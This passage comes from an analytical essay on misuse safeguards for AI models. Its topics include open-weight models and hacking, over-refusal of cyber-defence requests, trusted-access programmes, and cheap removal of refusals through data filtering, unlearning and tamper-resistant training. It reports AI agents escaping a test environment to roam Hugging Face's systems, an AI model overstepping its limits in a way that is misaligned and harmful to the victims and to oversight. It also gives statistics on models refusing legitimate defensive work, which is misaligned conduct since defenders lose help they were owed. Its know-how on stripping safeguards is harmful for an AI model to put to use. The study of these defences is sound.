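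The experience with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about how great the danger was in April. Its weights came out more than four months after the Mythos announcement, and defenders in Project Glasswing had used that time to find and repair flaws. Few attacks in September could mean either that the danger was always exaggerated or that the preparation worked.

A month is also a short time, because criminals have to set up the model, learn what it can do and choose targets, and victims may not notice a break-in until much later. Even a lasting calm could have several explanations. Attackers may have stayed with hosted models, or switched and gained little because finding a flaw was never their main difficulty. Or defenders may have gained more from AI than attackers, as Saxe argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. He also expects governments to retrain models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful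 cyberweapons, which they would have good reason to hide.

Some people called October 2026 "Black October". The most prominent flaws disclosed that month were in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code. At the end of the month, hackers also stole billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 25 October, Lambert (2026) asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, whether the two of them had been wrong about open models and hacking.

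Five days later he largely stood by his earlier view but conceded that "fine" had been too vague. He wrote that the word suited readers who already expected a difficult period but understated the trouble to everyone else. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability without predicting collapse.

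Lambert still thought that harm requires several things to go wrong at once. He cited an experiment in which Epoch AI staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit. That is a fair point, but criminals are already good at persuading people to click links. Building such a website takes a much scarcer skill, and the experiment shows that an open model can supply it.

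He revised his description of the disruption more than his forecast. Neither he nor the people he criticised had said how many additional attacks would count as an acceleration and how many as a disaster, so both sides could claim that what happened in October supported them.

### Why October's events are hard to attribute

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities rises when defenders search harder for flaws and report them. For example, The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used hosted models from OpenAI and Google. These findings are not evidence that criminals had switched to GLM-5.3.

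Attackers could still have used an open model to exploit the flaws once the news was out. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Neither fact shows which model, if any, the attackers used.

The Binance theft doesn't clearly show attackers switching to an unguarded model either. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigators described months of preparation, some of which may have taken place before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert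 says* (2026) that the other steps needed no AI.

Investigators usually have to work from the traces an attack leaves on the victim's computers, which may include malicious code and a record of connections. They cannot normally tell from the code which model wrote it. If the model was hosted, the provider's logs can show that it was used, as they did for the cases in Anthropic's report. If the attacker ran the model on their own machine, no third party has such logs.

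Even users may be mistaken about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also accuses Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Someone who chose Moonshot's service to avoid Claude's safeguards could have faced them anyway, although this could not happen with a downloaded copy of Kimi.

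### How researchers could measure switching

The best evidence would follow the same people from one model to another, as the dark-web study followed buyers through their Bitcoin payments. To measure switching between hosted models, AI companies could give a neutral body scrambled versions of the payment and device details of the accounts they ban. That body could then calculate what share of people banned by one company appear at another within, say, 30 days, without revealing the rest of either company's customers to the other.

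Police could record which downloaded AI models they find on computers seized in fraud, hacking and terrorism cases. Cases that began without a tip from an AI company would be the most informative, since they do not depend on the suspect having used a monitored service. The sample would still leave out people the police don't catch, but the files and chat histories could show whether a suspect switched to an unguarded model after a guarded one refused a request, had used an unguarded model all along, or never used one.

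When a provider suddenly tightens a classifier or withdraws a model, researchers could also check whether downloads of modified models, traffic to exposed machines and requests for help on criminal forums rise in the following weeks. They would need a comparison to separate the effect from general growth. For instance, if a provider tightened only its hacking classifier, switching should raise interest in unguarded models for hacking more than interest in those for pornography.

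To test whether GLM-5.3 increased harm, researchers should count successful attacks, not disclosed flaws. They could compare attacks that need skills the model newly provides, such as exploiting an unknown browser flaw, with attacks that don't, such as logging in with a stolen password. A faster rise in the first group after August 2026 would suggest that attackers had gained access to those skills. Investigators could then examine seized computers to learn how often the skills came from an open model. Lambert and his critics could make the result harder to dispute by publishing beforehand how large an increase would change their minds.

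## What strict safeguards do to lawful users

Lawful users can switch models as easily as misusers can. Some have more reason to switch, because a safeguard that blocks help with an attack also blocks much of the work of investigating one. If this delays investigators and lets an intruder do more damage, or if lawful users move to models without safeguards, those losses count against any harm the safeguard prevents.

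### Why defenders look like attackers

A classifier's only input is the text of a conversation, and Uren observed that security testers and criminals send much the same text. An analyst who finds malware on a hospital's server might ask a chatbot how the malware stays hidden, and the malware's author might ask the same question to improve it. Neither request shows who the sender works for or who owns the server.

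*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse lawful requests for help with cyber defence. The 2,390 requests came from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They most often refused requests for help with hardening a system against attack (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%).

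The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second try. A model has little reason to trust a claim of permission, because an attacker can type the same sentence.

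All three models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. It is still difficult to identify lawful requests, because even a better classifier that recognizes harmless uses of the word "payload" can't determine from a request who owns the server.

### Widening the margin

A provider that can't separate the two groups still has to decide which doubtful requests to block. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Let H be the harm done by answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a lawful one. Blocking is the better choice on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

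p > C/(C + H).

If H is 999 times C, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests close to that threshold are innocent, so a classifier that works as intended can still frustrate many people.

Because harmful requests are rare, a wider safety margin blocks many more lawful requests for each extra harmful one it catches. As an invented example, take 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow setting catches 90 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the lawful ones, or 999. A wide setting catches 99 and blocks 10% of the lawful ones, or 9,990. The wide setting therefore blocks 999 more lawful requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on H, which should count only marginal harm and so falls as open-weight models improve.

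Anthropic chose a very wide safety margin for Fable 5, partly to protect against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in June, after Amazon's researchers found a bypass, also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

At first, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. People could now ask about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still no use for professional biology research. Anthropic says the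 new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, so much of the original overblocking seems to have come from the hurry to release the model rather than from difficulty in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity with the next version, Fable 5.1. Some of the drop came from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not write attacks that exploit them.

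The average rate of blocking doesn't show how much a safeguard affects particular users. Someone planning a holiday may never notice a safeguard that makes a model nearly useless for some security work. Anthropic said that Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 had handed over even routine incident response and detection tasks.

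Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling the people affected, who accounted for about 0.03% of traffic by Anthropic's estimate. Fortune reported that the company apologised after complaints and made the blocks visible. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. However, a user who doesn't know about a block can't contest it, and may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the model's best.

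### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems and obtained several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. The following week, OpenAI announced that they were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

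Hugging Face's security staff had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. That meant giving a model many real attack commands. They first tried leading models through the providers' APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and it did in hours what Hugging Face says would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Some security teams would want that even if no provider ever refused their requests.

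Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting, in advance, a capable model that they can run themselves.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). His argument assumes that everyone who wants to misuse a model would switch to a Chinese one, but the cases in Anthropic's threat report suggest that some would not. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, made the fair point to Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code.

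The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the obstruction causes, because Hugging Face did not name the models it had tried or say how much time it had lost. The company also had unusually good alternatives, including engineers who work with open models every day and machines able to run a large one. If models had refused to help a small hospital with the same log, its staff might have had to read the log by hand.

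### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5's users lost all access to the model from 12 to 30 June 2026, when Anthropic switched it off to comply with the US order on foreign nationals. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that all its other models remained available, so the easiest substitute for most users was an older Claude model with its own safeguards.

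Usage data give some idea of whether customers switched to other developers' models. Vercel runs a gateway that companies use to send requests to models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of Fable 5's release, it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 became available on 16 June, four days into the suspension, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month.

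Vercel's totals don't suggest a mass departure of customers from Anthropic. Its share of tokens slipped from 32% in June to 30% in July, while its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July, but the rise began before the suspension, and most of it up to June came from DeepSeek's cheap models.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) makes a stronger claim using data from OpenRouter, a similar gateway. It reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% at the end of June, and that GLM models gained most of what Anthropic lost, rising from zero to 6.7%. The starting points exaggerate both changes. Anthropic's share was 19.1% the week before the release, and the post's daily figures show people using an older GLM model in early June, so GLM did not start from zero. A capable,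 low-priced new model would have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

It is harder to tell whether Fable 5's early users came back. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) found that the model's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. These figures don't establish Vercel's conclusion that the work returned and the customers were different, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days in June. If 100 teams tried it then, nine in ten July teams would be new whether all 100 returned among 1,000 July teams or only ten returned among 100.

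Spending records are consistent with Vercel's totals. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, based on payments made through the finance company Ramp, reports that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Among businesses that use AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open models rose by 0.2 points to 6.1%. First-time buyers still chose American companies, while some of the heaviest spenders were adding open models. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, a low share that Ramp Economics Lab attributes mainly to the model's price.

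Customers can switch models on Vercel's gateway by changing one line of code. Of the teams that used the gateway heavily in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The suspension may have persuaded some of them to keep a second supplier ready, but its effect can't be separated in these data from the effects of price and new releases. Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take similar action again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

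Company accounts also miss switching by individual employees. An employee whose approved chatbot refuses a request can paste it into a personal account with another provider, or into a free tool the employer has never checked. The employer loses its own protections, such as control over where confidential data goes, and neither Vercel nor Ramp would record the change. A survey could measure this switching only if it asked why people had gone elsewhere, because employees also use unapproved tools when the approved one is slow or their employer offers none.

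### Weaker models, vetted users and appeals

Providers have three main ways to reduce the burden on lawful users. They can answer a blocked request with a weaker model, give vetted people more freedom, or let users contest a block.

The first, which Anthropic uses for Fable 5, lowers C in the formula above because the user still gets an answer. It works well when the question is easy, and badly when the user needs the stronger model or the weaker one also refuses.

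Trusted access addresses the main problem more directly, because the provider checks who the user is outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. The same model writes the demonstration for a vetted defender, but still won't run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted users, will do that. OpenAI says this version is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

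Anthropic's scheme has three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave these terms at the start of December:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
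| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

The first level covers the kind of work Hugging Face was doing in July. But two days is a long time to wait during a break-in, so vetting mainly helps those who apply before they need it. OpenAI says it added Hugging Face to its own programme after the incident.

The conditions exclude many honest people. Anthropic offers no such access to users of its free plan. Independent testers, however skilled, can't get permission for penetration testing, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Approved firms need separate permission to serve clients. An October version of the Anthropic page also listed reasons for turning organisations down, including laws that could force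 them to share access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. An honest defender in a country with such laws may have to rely on an open-weight model.

Some of these rules have good reasons. Criminals have already stolen customers' credentials to use Claude, and an account with fewer restrictions is more valuable to them. Anthropic therefore requires extra login security and, by default, keeps users' data to check for misuse.

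In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, a small number compared with all the organisations that have computers to defend. To reach more of them, OpenAI had by August approved 16 companies, including IBM and CrowdStrike, to use its hacking models on their clients' behalf. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains that the clients receive the results but don't use the model themselves. This suits organisations that have no security staff but can pay a consultant.

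Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic warns vetted users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. In a letter published by Fintable (2026), its safeguards team directs them to a form for contesting a block. Staff then review the case and use it to improve the classifier. This may spare later users the same block, but someone responding to an incident needs an answer before the review is over.

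The companies describe their rules in much more detail than their results. Anthropic's page gives target times but not the share of applicants it approves. To judge trusted access, outsiders would need to know how many honest applicants each company rejects, how many impostors it admits, and how often approved users are still blocked. They could also repeat the student experiment with current models, giving half the teams vetted accounts and comparing how quickly each half repels the attackers.

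## Whether safeguards can be built into models that anyone can download

People who run a downloaded model on their own machines can avoid account vetting, classifiers and bans. The only safeguards certain to come with the model are those in its weights, which users can change. Casper and colleagues accept that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data. Developers can only try to make that retraining so laborious that few people finish it.

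### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material and leaves the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests largely intact. A model trained to refuse to help with a poisoning still contains information about which household products are toxic, because a parent may ask what to do after a child has swallowed one. Someone who removes the refusals therefore only has to get the model to answer again, which costs much less than teaching it new information.

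Anthropic tested how cheaply safeguards could be removed from GLM-5.3. Before anyone altered it, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's researchers had never used the removal technique before. They needed about $4,400 of computing, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. DonanımHaber reports that refusals fell from over 90% to 3%, while Tom's Hardware gives 6% for the modified GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. The modified GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

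The $4,400 cost applies only to the first copy, and DonanımHaber reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating when Anthropic published its results. For most people, the computers needed to run such a large model are a bigger obstacle than the safeguards.

Some users would not need a modified copy. Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI. Its models were also presumably protected by classifiers on its servers, so the comparison is partly between hosted and downloadable models in general. Better refusal training might have made GLM-5.3 harder to jailbreak, but it would not have stopped people from removing the safeguards. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight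 models, but warned that people who host it themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The researchers had a language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A classifier could check the remaining 8% and pick out the dangerous ones, so that an article on treating flu could be kept even if it mentioned a pathogen. Because the keyword search cleared most of the documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

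O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all the data, with no filtering. The strictest filter removed every document that the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

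The multiple-choice test questions covered harmless facts that are close to weapons work. Models can often guess the answers to such questions from how they are written, and one that always picked the longest of the four answers would have got 46% right on the original version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also added a harder test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They matched the unfiltered model in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, and they kept their knowledge of school and college biology.

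O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the material throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which can accidentally weaken refusals, did not restore any of the missing biology knowledge.

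The ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, and they expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. Researchers had spent over $200,000 on the documents and test questions used in the study, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. That estimate could be too high, because an attacker doesn't need to write test questions and much of the material consists of published biology papers. But text that teaches someone to make a weapon is probably harder to find than text that helps a model pass a harmless test, so the estimate could also be too low.

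The evidence that filtering did no damage elsewhere is also incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their check on harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with what they had removed. A virologist might well find the filtered model worse, and the results don't rule that out. The filters were deliberately broad and removed many harmless documents, though a more accurate classifier could reduce this loss.

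Later results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a second successful attempt to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also report that OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another did not. Larger models may also need stricter filters because they can learn a fact from fewer examples, or work it out from harmless pieces that the filter let through. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

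Besides filtering out dangerous documents, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite them with false information, then mixed the results into the training data, hoping to make the model even harder to retrain. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models focus more on biology in general, which helped them guess answers on the tests.

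### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in few places. A model can't easily infer a particular laboratory technique if its training data doesn't describe it, and most chatbot users will never notice that it's missing.

Filtering training data works much less well on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models less resistant to jailbreaks. A model may need examples of abuse to recognise and avoid it, and it needs no special knowledge to be rude. Very narrow topics are also difficult to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering an entire scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering a niche within it, presumably because a model can reconstruct the niche from the surrounding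 field. A developer who wants a durable filter may therefore have to remove a good deal of useful science from the training data.

In cybersecurity, the harmful skill overlaps with ordinary programming. To repair a program that crashes when someone types an unexpectedly long name, a programmer has to work out what the program does with that input. An attacker does the same to learn whether the crash offers a way in. Removing every text that teaches this reasoning from the training data would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* uses coding as an example of this conflict between safety and usefulness. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills at all.

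Removing hacking manuals from GLM-5.3's original training text would not have prevented its improvement at hacking, because Z.AI produced that improvement through practice. If Z.AI had left out the practice, the model would probably have been weaker at hacking. A user who wanted the stronger model would then have had to build the practice environments and pay for the training, which is likely to cost much more than removing refusals. Defenders would also have had a weaker model to work with.

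### Restoring missing knowledge with documents

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned if a user gives it a scientific paper or lets it search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the models performed well when given the abstract containing the answer. This problem is likely to get worse as models get better at using the information they are given, and because people increasingly use AI agents that can search the web.

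O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when that person is an expert. A novice faced with unfamiliar terms gains more from a model, which can explain each step and compare the document with others. But the novice must still find the right documents, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn by reading. Filtering probably offers the most protection where the dangerous information is scarce or scattered.

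The same weakness could be useful to companies that host models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the model for everyone, then let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. A vetted vaccine researcher would get full answers, and someone who jailbroke the public version would find little to extract. This works only while the provider controls the database, so it doesn't protect a model that people run themselves.

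### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer with a finished model may not want to pay for a new one. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from the existing model. The developer collects one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain, then trains the model to do badly on the first set and as well as before on the second.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a related method called circuit breaking. As a model processes text, each layer produces a pattern of internal activity. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble the patterns that dangerous texts produce while preserving those for harmless texts. At first it worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test, and its effects on general ability were similarly small.

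The two methods performed differently when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even when the new training data was ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without noticing. Other unlearning methods have failed in similar ways. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, and Tse and colleagues cite a study in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught a model that knowledge from scratch, so it must still have been in the weights.

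Unlearning methods such as circuit breaking can still add protection to filtering. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the text they were given contained the answer, while filtered models did not. Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. However, every combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and supplied the relevant documents, which a determined attacker could presumably also do.

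### Training a model to resist modification

In ordinary refusal training, a developer rewards the model for behaving well in its current form. Tamper-resistant training also accounts for changes someone might make to the model later. The developer simulates an attack on the model, measures how well it works, and adjusts the weights to make the same attack less effective next time. After many rounds, removing the safeguard should ideally cost nearly as much as training a new model.

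Later tests were less favorable to one of the best-known attempts, by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using the method because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two independent evaluations which found that it resisted retraining poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues add in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that small changes to an attacker's training settings have defeated safeguards that their developers had presented as tamper-resistant.

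O'Brien and colleagues used latent adversarial training, a related method that takes less computation. They disturbed the model's internal activity in ways chosen to bring out unwanted answers, and trained it to behave well anyway. Adding this to circuit breaking helped against some prompt-based attacks, but overall circuit breaking performed about equally well with or without it. Neither version resisted retraining nearly as well as filtering the training data did.

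These methods are difficult to get right because an attacker can choose an attack that the developer didn't think to prepare for. Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of modification that a safeguard may have to survive, including some that people routinely use to make models smaller or cheaper to run. Current safeguards typically fail against at least one of the eight.

A newer idea is for the developer to steer selected knowledge into separate modules during pretraining, then leave those modules out of the public release. The released model would lack that knowledge, so an attacker couldn't unlock it, and the developer could keep the complete model for trusted users. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale. For hacking, the method's success would again depend on whether the dangerous skill can be separated from ordinary programming.

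### Testing the model an attacker would have

Because users can remove weak safeguards, testing a model as released may badly understate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model with its safeguards and a copy with them removed.

They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers. The first, c, is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, based on 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The second, a, is its accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. If removing the safeguards raises c from c0 to c1 and leaves a unchanged, then

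safety gap = a(c1 − c0).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has an accuracy of 0.3 and a large one 0.7, and that both answer 5% of dangerous requests before their refusals are removed and 95% afterwards. The gap is 0.27 for the small model (0.3 × 0.9) and 0.63 for the large one (0.7 × 0.9). The refusals are equally fragile in both, but removing them exposes more capability in the large model. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the gap widened with model size in two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, across sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

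The score is rough. A model that answers every question by guessing at random would get about 0.25, because each knowledge question has four choices. A high score also does not show that a model could guide someone through a real attack. The score is more useful for comparing copies of one model than for deciding whether a release is safe.

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what leading open-weight developers had disclosed by mid-2025 and found no sign of thorough tests on models with their safeguards removed. Alibaba had published a brief safety test of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards in place. Meta said it had assessed the chemical, biological and other weapons risks of its Llama models but gave no methods or results. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its models.

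OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025 with *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its study of gpt-oss. According to Tse and colleagues, the researchers deliberately adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with other open-weight and hosted models to estimate the added risk. This is a much better basis for deciding whether to release the weights than the original model's refusal rate, because it estimates the added risk from the copy that a capable attacker could make. The developer can also do this testing while it can still keep the weights private.

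Such a study can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because the company's staff may have missed a better method of adapting the model, and attackers have years to find one.

Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing a necessary step for open-weight release. They want auditors to have full access to the weights, because tests that only send prompts to a model give only a lower bound on what it can do after modification. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the model's tools or how they release it. Outside groups can do worst-case testing on any published model, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

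### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios reported that the company planned to use that time to test and strengthen the safety controls while selected security partners tried the model.

The two-week delay gave those partners some time with the model before criminals could get it. That may be enough time to find a serious flaw and write a fix, but it is seldom enough for everyone who runs the affected software to install the fix. Defenders in Project Glasswing had months with Mythos Preview. The delay also gave Z.AI a chance to change its mind, which is valuable if a developer is prepared to do so.

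The two weeks of testing could not make the safeguards last, because it did nothing to make removing them expensive. Anthropic published its results from removing them a month after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Those companies can keep their restrictions in place for as long as they want, but Z.AI's ended the day it published the weights.

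Z.AI released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. A stricter licence could have banned attacks or the removal of safeguards. Criminals would have ignored such a ban, but it would have given Z.AI grounds to demand that hosting companies and platforms, which have reputations and assets to protect, take down modified copies. The effect would still have been limited because, as Tse and colleagues note, people who upload modified models often drop the original restrictions. Z.AI gave up this weak form of control in exchange for wider lawful use.

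Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, present the release as an example of good practice. Their own framework, published later in the year, sets a more demanding standard. It reserves immediate full release for models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards or retrained the model for harm. It allows riskier models to be released in stages, but the last stage still gives the same people the same weights. A developer following the framework would need evidence beyond the delay itself that GLM-5.3's risk was acceptable with its safeguards removed, or that defenders had used the delay to make it acceptable.

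### What would show that a built-in safeguard lasts

A convincing test would use two large models that differ only in the safeguard. Independent teams would get the weights of the safeguarded model, several months, and a fixed budget for computing, data and staff. They could retrain the model, supply it with documents and connect it to tools. The organisers would then report the smallest amount any team spent to make the safeguarded model match the other one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* come closest to such a pair, but they have less than a fortieth as many parameters as GLM-5.3.

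A natural way to test unlearning is to compare the "unlearned" model with a filtered model, which never had the knowledge. The developer has probably removed the knowledge if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to the filtered model, but has only hidden it if restoring it takes a hundredth as much.

Tests of a safeguard should have the same budget as the best-equipped group likely to publish its results, since everyone else can use that group's copy of the model. New teams would also have to repeat the tests as methods improve. To be useful, a safeguard would have to last longer than the capability lag, or at least long enough for defenders to prepare.

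Finally, the organisers should ask virologists, security testers and other professionals to do their normal work with both models, without telling them which is which. If a safeguard withstands every attack because it has made the model useless in their field, those professionals would switch to a substitute.

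## Whether safety tools carry over to another model or design

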